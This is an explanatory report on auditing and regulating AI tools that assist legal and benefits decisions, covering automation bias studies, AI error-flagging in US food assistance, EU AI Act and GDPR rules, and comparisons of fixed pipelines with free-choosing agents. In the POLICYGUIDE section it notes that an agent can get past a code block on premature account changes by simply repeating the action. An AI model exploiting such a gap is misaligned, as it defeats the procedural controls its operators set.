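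*Brain API* (2026) describes software that chooses among actions an AI agent might take and stores the alternatives with the choice. For a small test, the software's developers wrote six questions that an auditor might ask. The stored record contained the answers to all six, while the log of a conventional checker, which only accepts or rejects a single proposal, contained the answers to two. The choice could also be worked out again from the record in all ten cases tested.

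The comparison favored the new design because two of the questions concerned alternatives that a conventional checker never receives. Repeating the choice meant taking the highest-ranked option that the record listed as having passed the rules. This shows that the record is internally consistent, but an auditor would still have to check whether the ranking and the rules were right.

### Do people look?

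The last entry in the trace, "confirmed the date", could come from a reviewer who compared the stamp with the finding or from one who clicked without looking. Solozobov notes that trace data alone cannot distinguish a real human intervention from a ceremonial one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* leaves to future studies the questions of how auditors use such records and whether having them changes anyone's behavior.

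The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Three experiments in public administration, the last with 1,345 civil servants, compared advice from an algorithm with the same kind of advice from a human expert and found no evidence of automation bias. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious. The comparison also does not show how often people follow bad advice from either source.

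*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave specialists tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine had similar conditions, but their evidence of the bias was much weaker. This suggests that trained officials who care about the result will check more carefully than the average experiment implies, though it is weaker evidence about officials who have four minutes per case.

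Some people follow wrong advice even on easy tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. Neither group was made up of benefits officers or court clerks, so the figures can't be applied directly to them.

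The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI.

A review screen encourages clerks to accept flags if accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written paragraph. A registry could instead require the clerk to type the date from the stamp before the finding appears. Code could then compare the two dates, and the trace would contain evidence that someone had read the page. This would add a few seconds per case, and none of these experiments tested it.

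Quotations with page links should also reduce the effort, but the Los Angeles trial can't show how much they contributed, because the unaided students had neither quotations nor recommendations. Measuring that would require a third group that saw the same recommendations without quotations.

### AI flags in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 36 million Americans buy food, and several states have started using AI to look for mistakes in SNAP cases. These systems may not be fixed decision flows, but they show how much an affected person can check in practice.

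Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators to find possible errors before the state approves a case, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case by mistake.

Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk so that staff can start with the most likely ones. SAS reported that the product helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the system has not caused wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's lawmakers have approved $4 million for similar technology. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors*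 (2026) calls the states' systems "untested".

States have a financial reason to hurry. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will have to pay up to 15% of the benefits themselves. Michigan's rate last year was nearly 10%, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials, so a state could lower its rate with a tool that also wrongly turns people away.

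Michigan's SNAP applicants learn little about how AI is used to review their cases. When a reporter asked whether the state tells applicants about the AI, a spokesperson said it tells them their information may be verified "through data matching and review processes" (Michigan Advance, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). That description doesn't mention AI or give applicants a way to find out what the tool flagged. The department also said its staff use the tools to flag discrepancies and remain responsible for every decision.

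In July 2026 the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan asked the state for records about the AI tool it uses to assess SNAP applications, including the text of any notice to applicants, records of inaccurate output, and error rates among applicants with limited English or incomplete papers. In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the group also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. It cited federal guidance under which a state that wants to use such a tool must explain how it will audit the tool's individual actions for an appeal and monitor its accuracy, and asked whether Michigan had followed this procedure.

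In Michigan, people could not check the flags that an automated system raised against them. The system, MiDAS, began reviewing unemployment benefits in 2013 and accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's income instead of using their individual paychecks. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told Michigan Advance that people could get a human review only by appealing to an administrative judge. She argued that even this review was meaningless because nobody could explain how the system had reached its conclusions.

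A trace could provide a more useful notice, whether or not the law requires one. It might read, "Your pay stub of 12 June shows $620, and your application lists $540." The applicant could answer that the stub included a one-time payment for unused vacation, or that it belonged to someone else with the same name. An auditor could not learn either fact from the trace, because neither was in the file. Similarly, the appellant whose letter arrived late might have a receipt showing that a guard accepted it on 3 June and left it in a tray for two days.

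### Can a tidy record make a weak finding look strong?

Suppose the registry's blurred stamp shows 3 June, but character recognition reads it as 5 June. The quotation check still succeeds, and the code calculates that the appeal is two days late. A judge then sees a dated entry with version numbers, a quotation and a completed check. A clerk's handwritten note reading "late?" would rest on the same blurred stamp, but the judge could see from the question mark that the clerk was unsure.

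This is a serious objection to fixed flows, because they produce tidy records for every case, including the ones they get wrong. None of the experiments on automation bias compared tidy records with untidy ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Linking the quotation to an image of the stamp as well as to the recognized text would at least let the judge see the blur.

Defenders of these systems can reply that an orderly record also lets auditors measure how often findings are wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the result matches the original and why it sometimes does not. A model that misreads the blurred stamp the same way each time would score 100% on this test. For legal findings, the auditor therefore also has to read the page behind each sampled finding, preferably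 before seeing the model's answer, and compare the two.

If an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen dates and finds 12 wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 5%. The registry could publish that figure and show it next to each finding. If the auditor also sampled enough blurred scans and found one date in ten wrong, the judge in this example would have good reason to look at the stamp.

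SNAP already has a system for auditing decisions. Each month, Michigan selects cases at random and checks whether households received the right amount and whether denials were correct, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*. Federal staff then review about half of those cases again, according to the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate*. The US Department of Agriculture publishes each state's error rate, and *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports the latest figures.

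These reviews measure the final decisions, not the AI flags, so they don't show how often MiCARA is wrong. Reviewers could find out with little extra work by noting, for each sampled case, whether the tool raised a flag and whether the flag was right. They would need to publish false flags and missed errors separately. For example, if a registry reported only how many late appeals it had let through, that figure wouldn't show how many appellants it had wrongly turned away.

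## Does limiting the model's role change what the law requires?

If the late appeal program ran in the European Union, the AI Act could apply because the program contains a language model, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it processes personal data automatically, and national law because a public body acts on the result. Limiting the model's role changes the legal requirements most under the AI Act.

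### Which uses are high-risk?

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which remain legal. The provider, usually the organization that develops the system, has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, also has duties. For example, a public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

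Three of the high-risk uses matter most here:

- Courts: helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.
- Public benefits: evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them.
- Asylum and migration: helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints.

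The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains these categories with examples. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The Commission accepted comments until 23 July 2026 and, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

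The European Commission interprets the court category broadly. A system can fall within it even if it recommends no decision or assesses only one element of a case. A European version of the Default Assistant would therefore probably be high-risk, since it answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each legal requirement. The category excludes keyword search, transcription of hearings, assignment of cases by workload, and tools that a party's own lawyer uses. It also excludes checks that someone has paid a court fee or that a lawyer has a power of attorney, which resemble checks in the Polish procurement pipeline.

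### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if its part in the decision is small enough. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
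4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A fixed flow is most likely to qualify if the model performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task. The act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A model does this when it reads a stamp and returns a date in a schema. Preparatory tasks, such as indexing or translating, come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it.

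The European Commission excludes value judgments from narrow procedural tasks. A model is performing a narrow procedural task if it sorts a visa applicant's papers into "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful" or scores them.

None of the conditions concerns how often the system is wrong, and the Commission's draft adds no separate test of risk. A tool that writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews can qualify as preparatory. The Home Office's summary tool might also have qualified if the United Kingdom were still in the EU, even though 22% of its summaries failed specialist checks in 2026.

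The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or economic situation. Simply sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, and neither is reading the date on a stamp. The answer is less clear for a program that uses pay slips to work out whether someone is poor enough for a benefit. Each step may be simple arithmetic, but the result arguably evaluates the person's economic situation.

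Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document the decision before the system goes on the market or into use. The document must describe the system's purpose and explain why its use is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. Providers must also register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, simplified the registration but kept both duties. National authorities can request the document, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

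### Three versions of the late appeal program

Suppose three developers each offer the tribunal a program, and the tribunal counts as a judicial authority. The table compares their designs with examples from the draft guidelines. Some of the examples concern benefits, so those are only a rough guide to how the Commission would treat a court.

| What the model does | Closest examples | Likely classification |
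|---|---|---|
| Extracts the date from the stamp | Exempt: answering a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt if a clerk does the rest; uncertain if code uses the date to raise a flag |
| Marks the time limit as "not satisfied" | May be exempt: detecting incomplete forms. High-risk: flagging possible irregularities in benefit applications | Probably high-risk, but uncertain |
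| Recommends that the tribunal reject the appeal | High-risk: recommending whether to grant unemployment benefits | High-risk |

The design that only extracts a date is the most likely to qualify for the exemption. In the benefits example, a chatbot gives a case handler facts from the applicant's file, and the case handler reviews them before deciding. If the chatbot answered legal questions about that applicant's eligibility, it would be high-risk.

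In a fixed flow, however, code uses the date to count the days and raise the flag. The European Commission would assess connected components as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Its example is a court system that extracts facts from similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The fact extraction alone could be exempt, but the whole system is high-risk.

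It is uncertain whether the same reasoning covers the late appeal program. The flag could end the appellant's case, which suggests the reasoning applies. The Commission would also deny the exemption to a tool that recommends whether a case is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation, and lateness usually affects admissibility. But the draft makes an exception for "only technical checks", and adding 30 days to a date may be one. The main passage on combined systems also refers to several AI systems working together, and a line of code that counts days is not an AI system.

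A cautious developer would plan for the program to be classified as high-risk, because the Commission wants the exemption interpreted narrowly. Oddly, this means that a program that shows the date and leaves a hurried clerk to count the days has a better claim to the exemption than one that always counts them correctly.

The rules for a model that marks requirements as unmet depend largely on the requirement. Noticing an empty field in a form takes no legal judgment, and the European Commission accepts that a tool may flag such forms so that staff can return them. But the Commission treats a tool that flags possible irregularities in benefit applications as high-risk, even though a case handler takes over, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. A program that flags an applicant's excuse as unreasonable would also fit that description, as would Michigan's MiCARA if it operated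 in the EU.

Similarly, in asylum cases, software can highlight word-for-word differences between an applicant's two statements without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it identifies which differences affect the applicant's credibility.

A model that recommends an outcome is high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Commission states that a provider cannot avoid the classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so providing it does not exempt a system from those duties.

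Removing the model could take the program outside the AI Act. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system, and the act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the registry typed the date of receipt into its database and code did everything else, the act would probably not apply. It would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging rule either.

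### When the duties begin

The duties for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments to the AI Act postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

One reason was a lack of technical standards. Developers had been waiting for them because authorities presume that a system that follows an official standard meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

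### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether the processing uses AI or ordinary code. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need such a law to make these decisions.

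If the late appeal program rejected appeals without a reviewer, Article 22 could apply even though the model only read a date. Moving work from the model to code makes a decision more predictable, but the decision is still just as automated.

Adding a reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem, as the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 shows. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA declined to tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

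The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the borrower could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

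SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, so it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to a flag that an appeal is two days late. The argument for extending it would be strongest if reviewers nearly always followed the flags. If clerks rejected 990 of 1,000 flagged appeals and seldom opened the page with the stamp, an appellant could plausibly argue that the program had made the decision. The high rate of agreement wouldn't prove this by itself, since those 990 flags may have been right.

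GDPR guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities have endorsed also require more than a token human step. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who has four minutes per case, or who sees only the highlighted quotation, may not meet that standard.

### What the person can demand to know

When Article 22 covers a decision, the person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her finances inadequate.

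The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

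Coded rules make such an explanation easy to produce. The registry could write, "We received your appeal on 5 June. The last day was 3 June. If we had received it by then, it would have been in time." Sending the appellant the whole trace would probably not satisfy the court, although the registry would need the trace to write those three sentences.

A model's finding that a hospital stay was not a reasonable excuse is harder to explain. The developer could change the length of the stay and run the model again, but the new answer might differ for some other reason. The test would also show only which facts changed the answer, not why they changed it.

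### France and Germany

A French ruling shows why fixed logic can be an advantage for a public body. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed agencies to base some individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. It did so because of the law's safeguards, which include a right to have a person reconsider the decision. The agency must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it worked in their case. The Council concluded that agencies cannot rely solely on algorithms that may revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval.

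A coded 30-day limit passes this test because it changes only when a programmer changes it. A language model is a harder case. It normally doesn't revise itself while processing files, so it may not be the kind of self-learning algorithm the Council had in mind. But a provider can replace a commercial model without the agency's approval, as may have happened in the Aethis tests. Even if the agency keeps one version, it may be unable to explain in detail why the model read a document as it did. The requirement to give such an explanation seems a bigger obstacle for language models than the ban on self-revision.

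Germany restricts full automation by type of decision, whatever algorithm is used. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose among several lawful results. For example, code could reject a late objection to an agency's decision if the objection must fail and a law allows automation, but a person has to decide if an official "may" accept the objection.

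A vague legal term doesn't by itself give an authority a margin of its own, because German courts usually decide for themselves what the term means. Section 35a therefore doesn't automatically reserve every question about what is "reasonable" for an official, although there may be other good reasons to reserve them.

German law also requires agencies that automate such acts to consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automated procedure would miss. For example, a fixed flow that searches only for the registry's stamp would miss the guard's receipt, dated 3 June, held by the appellant whose appeal was late. The flow needs some way for such a document to reach an official.

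### A coded formula in Idaho

In the United States, people have challenged coded formulas under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. *K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula Idaho used to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and the formula used that record to calculate the budget.

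Many people's budgets fell, and the notices did not adequately explain why. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected them from the cuts while the case continued. Although the formula gave the same budget for the same answers, the trial court ruled in 2016 that the formula itself violated due process, because the state had built it on flawed data and it produced unreliable results. The state could still use a formula, but the court required it to fix this one and test it regularly.

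### What a designer gains, and what remains

A developer who limits the model to extracting facts has a reasonable chance of avoiding the AI Act's high-risk duties, at least if a person draws the legal conclusion. If code draws it, the main gains are instead that the agency can explain the result more easily and, in France or Germany, may be able to automate simple decisions that it could not leave to a language model.

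The exemption can also leave the affected person with fewer rights. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for high-risk systems. If the late appeal program were exempt, the appellant would have to rely on national law or on the GDPR, which might not apply because a reviewer made the decision. An agency could still give everyone the explanation, which would take little work if the result came from a coded rule.

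Even an exempt program has to comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy, security and the use of health data, such as a medical certificate sent in by an appellant. The agency remains responsible for the coded rule, and a court can overturn a decision based on a wrong deadline however the program is classified.

The classification can also change after the program is in use. Suppose the tribunal buys an exempt tool that reads dates, and a year later a manager adds a prompt that has the model suggest whether each excuse is reasonable. The European Commission warns that an organization can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The tribunal would then be responsible for the risk management, documentation and testing it might have expected its supplier to handle.

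## What does a fixed flow miss, and when should the model choose its own steps?

A program is easier to explain and check if the model answers only the questions that programmers wrote in advance. But the program may miss anything in the file that those questions don't cover.

### A letter on page 38

Suppose a debt buyer in Los Angeles requests a default judgment and attaches the original lender's records. Page 38 of the file is a letter in which the defendant tells the lender that someone else opened the account in her name and that she has gone to the police. The Default Assistant checks seven requirements, and none of them concerns identity theft.

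The program would run its usual searches, each for a few pages about one point, so the letter might never reach the model. The search for the debtor's address might return the letter, which has an address at the top, but at that node the model copies out only passages about the address. The contract, the balance and the chain of title could all be in order, since an account that a thief opened produces the same paperwork as any other. The program would report seven satisfied requirements and raise no flag.

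The team's accuracy test could not detect this kind of miss, because the law students labeled every case on the same seven requirements. The assistant would score 100% on this file. An attorney with a paper checklist and four minutes might also miss the letter, so the list is part of the problem. But someone who leafs through the file for a payment date may come across the letter by accident, which is less likely for someone who follows links to the quoted pages.

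An unfamiliar document does less harm when it replaces one the program expects. Suppose the tribunal in the late appeal example starts accepting appeals through a website, which issues a confirmation instead of a stamp. The search finds no stamp, so the finding has no date and the code sends the case to a clerk. A clerk spends a few minutes on each online appeal until someone adds a node for confirmations, but nobody loses an appeal because of the change. The debt case has everything the program expects, so no missing item sends it to a clerk.

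A fact in the file can also show that an earlier step was wrong. The late appeal program takes the notification date, 4 May, from the registry's database. Suppose the appellant explains on page 2 of the appeal letter that the tribunal wrote to an old address and that the decision arrived on 20 May. If the time limit runs from that day, it ends on 19 June, and the appeal of 5 June is in time. A clerk who read page 2 would go back and question the date in the database. The program gives the model only the stamped page and therefore flags the appeal as late.

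A new statute causes a similar problem. If the legislature adds an eighth requirement for debt buyers, the program will go on checking seven until someone changes it. An agent that searched the law in every case could find the new section, but it might miss it in some cases and so check two defendants' cases in the same week against different requirements.

### How law students and models move through a task

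In *LawFlow*, Das, Le and colleagues (2025) studied how often people depart from a planned sequence. Law students played lawyers helping a client set up a small business, and computer science students played the clients. The law students logged each step against a plan that law faculty and students had helped to write. The plan had five parts: gathering information, deciding on a recommendation, writing a memo, drafting the company's agreement and, where necessary, assessing tax. The team then gave two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the same scenarios and had them choose their steps one at a time.

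| Average per scenario | Law students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to earlier steps | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Moves between parts of the task | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Share of planned steps taken | 53% | 77% |

In three of the ten scenarios, the students went back to gathering information after they had started on the recommendation. o1 went through the first four parts in order every time. The students also skipped more steps than o1. Most of the scenarios involved little tax, and the students took 39% of the tax steps, while o1 took 85% and DeepSeek-R1 took 19%.

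The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The students had a client in the room who could mention something new, while the models had to imagine the client's replies and so had less reason to go back. The number of returns also varied widely among the students, with a mean of 13.4 and a standard deviation of 16.2. Both models date from around the start of 2025.

The results suggest that a straight-line pipeline may work poorly for any task in which information arrives along the way, such as interviewing a client. Default review is different, because the file is complete when the review begins and the reviewer can't question anyone. But the results don't support using agents either, since the two models were free to return to earlier steps and hardly ever did.

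Das and colleagues also had a model evaluate the students' agreements. The model often criticized omissions that a legal expert and the students defended as deliberate, such as operational details that belong in a separate document. A program that checks every file against a full list will also flag deliberate omissions like these.

### Does code freeze the law?

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warned that turning legal rules and procedures into algorithms gives them "a new kind of permanency". Common law already tends to follow past decisions, and Crootof worried that systems in which judges and software decide together will strengthen this tendency until the law stagnates and courts lose legitimacy.

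Worledge and colleagues cite this argument and reply that the Default Assistant's requirements are separate, so developers can change one with little effect on the rest. The work does seem modest. Labeling all of the team's cases three times for an eighth requirement would take about 20 hours at the law students' pace of about two minutes per requirement. Developers would also have to write and test the new searches and prompts.

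Worledge and colleagues add that software could make it easier for a court to change its practice. For example, the stricter reading of the hearsay rules would make manual review more expensive. If a program did part of the extra checking, that expense would be a weaker reason to keep the old reading.

This reply works for changes that a court has already decided to make, but less well for changes that nobody has thought of yet. Courts often develop the law because someone noticed a case that the existing rules handled badly. If the program never shows anyone the letter on page 38, nobody has a reason to propose an eighth requirement. Looser rules such as DCR graphs, which allow any step they don't forbid, leave more room for unusual cases, but they still cover only steps that someone has listed.

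### The case for less code around the model

Some developers would remove much of the code and let a strong model choose its own steps. Their main argument is that code written to make up for a model's weaknesses becomes a burden once the weaknesses are gone.

An engineer at Anthropic describes such a case in a post about building whole applications with AI. In the first version of the harness, the program around the model, one agent planned the application, another built it in stages and a third tested each stage. With Claude Opus 4.5, this harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game that worked, while the single agent's game did not respond to the player. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the stages but kept the planner, because the model built less ambitious applications without it. The tester remained worth its cost only on tasks that the model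 couldn't do reliably by itself.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on machine-learning tasks. An agent with a few simple tools and a single long session was tested against four elaborate harnesses that had the same models and the same time. The simple agent did as well as the harnesses or better with every leading model tested. One harness had a higher average, but only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was uncertain.

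*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to fixed flows. It compares two ways of running the same model through a procedure. In one, the prompt contains the entire procedure and the model keeps track of which step it is on. In the other, the model follows instructions from a program built with LangGraph, the library behind the Default Assistant. A language model graded 200 conversations for each arrangement.

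| Procedure | Steps | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with the procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support for Zoom | 14 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17% | 5% |

A hand-built flow may also limit what a newer model can do. The Default Assistant gives GPT-4.1 a few pages at a time. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that models with room for a million tokens are now affordable, and an average file of 55 pages would fill a small part of that. The search that selects pages is also the step most likely to miss the identity theft letter. A current model that received the whole file might find it, although nobody has tested this.

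There are several reasons for caution. Machine-learning tasks give an agent a score to work with, which legal files lack. Dennis and colleagues studied conversations, in which a customer can say anything at any point, and a rigid program handles that worse than it handles a finished file. They also kept the written procedure and removed only the code that enforces it. Without that code, there is no assurance that every step will run.

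Written instructions alone can be a weak substitute for a fixed flow. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a benchmark called ANCHOR, which gives agents rules about matters such as the order of work, what they may modify and what they must report. The best system followed 70.1% of the individual rules but followed every rule in only 19.0% of tasks.

Even strong models gain from some simple outside structure. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) notes that systems which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad used a plain loop that keeps a set of candidate solutions, extends them, and discards those that fail a check. Some of the code around a model also serves purposes unrelated to the model's weaknesses. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), a comparison of three agent harnesses, found that one was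 shrinking as models improved while another was gaining session records and ways to recover from a crash. A court would need session records no matter how good the model became.

### Agents in legal research

Unlike checking a debt buyer's file, open legal research does not start from a known list. In *Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent is asked whether a Chinese court automatically blacklists a debtor who misses the court's 25-day deadline. The agent searches for the criteria and finds that they depend on whether the debtor is able to pay, so it looks up how the law defines that ability. A programmer could not have written this second search without knowing the result of the first. The agent then searches for exemptions, and finally for a case that shows how courts apply the rules, and concludes that blacklisting is not automatic.

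Pang and colleagues compared this free choice of searches with fixed numbers of searches on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark. The agent scored 57.4 out of 100 when it chose its own searches, 54.0 when it had to search once and 54.7 when it had to search three times. When a language model graded the answers instead, the scores were closer, at 64.0, 61.7 and 62.8. The fixed versions also had different prompts, and the team had trained the agent to choose its own searches, so the test favors free choice. The agent used about twice as many tokens as a simpler system with ordinary retrieval.

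A single search is sometimes enough. *L-MARS* (2025) tested several systems on 50 legal questions whose answers depend on recent information. Without searching, the model got 84% right. Every system that searched before writing got 90% to 92%, whether the search was simple or elaborate. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small advantage for elaborate search.

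Agents do much less well on harder questions. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practicing US attorneys. Each agent could search the web and a case-law database, open documents and return to them later. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on the attorneys' list and all its citations were valid.

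The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave fully correct answers to 42.9% of the questions. Without tools it scored 8.7%, so most of its success depended on finding and reading sources. It took about 12 rounds of work per question, the fewest of any model. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 rounds and got 15.5% right. Across all models, the average was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities and 29.9% on the rest. The average was 28.7% on questions that depended on whether a rule was still in force, which is relevant to whether an agent can be relied on to notice a new statute.

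These models came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark also did not compare them with a fixed flow, such as a pipeline that searches statutes, then cases, then later amendments. Its baseline was a single call without tools, which is much weaker. The results therefore show that agents need to search, but not that they need to choose the order of their searches.

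Partial scores were much higher. Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points, so many of its wrong answers were mostly right. An attorney who confirms every authority cited in such an answer can still miss one that was left out.

### Sending only some questions to an agent

An organization can use both designs and let a program choose between them. *Compliance Brain Assistant* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that answers employees' questions about legal and internal requirements. A small router model sends general questions down a fixed path with at most one document search, and sends questions about particular internal records to an agent with several tools.

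| Arrangement | 50 general questions: answers that passed | 54 questions about records: expected keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path only | 76% | 9.8% |
| Agent only | 42% | 69.7% |
| Router | 82% | 67.5% |

The fixed path had no tools for opening the records, so its low score of 9.8% was inevitable. The agent, which scored 42%, had access to the same document search as the fixed path but often chose a faster, cruder tool and stopped after one step. On general questions, the router beat the fixed path by three answers out of 50.

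In a separate test, the router matched the experts' recommended path on 13 of 15 questions. It sent one easy question to the agent, which may only waste time, and one hard question down the fixed path, which can produce a confident answer to a simpler question than the one asked. *AgenticRAG* (2026) recommends a similar switch for searching company documents, based on trials before release.

A router of this kind would not have helped with the identity theft letter, because it uses only the question, which is the same in every default case. It would have to process the file first to detect that it was unusual.

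### Keeping the agent's place in code

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, let an agent handle the conversation while code keeps track of the procedure. A model first turns a company's policy into a graph of steps, which people check. Then, each time the customer writes something, this happens:

1. A second model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the graph, starting from the position that code has stored for each open request.
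2. It moves forward past every step that the evidence satisfies. A customer's word is enough for a choice or for consent, but eligibility needs confirmation from the company's records.
3. At the first unsatisfied step, it writes a message that tells the agent what to do next.
4. Code stores the new position.

If the agent tries to change a customer's account too early, code blocks the attempt once and calls the verifier again. However, the agent can still make the change by immediately repeating the action.

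Kang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.4 on simulated customer service. They measured the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts, which penalizes inconsistency. On average across three kinds of business, this share rose from 42% to 62%, and nearly all of the gain came from airline and telecom tasks. They also tested the design with some parts removed to find out which ones mattered.

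| Arrangement | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Agent with a verifier that uses the policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Full design | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The full design helped most in the telecom test, where the policy contains long chains in which the agent must diagnose a fault, give an instruction and check the result. The agent alone reached the right outcome by the right procedure in 17.5% of attempts, and the full design raised this to 56.2%. The verifier added about $0.40 per conversation. Each test used 40 or 50 tasks.

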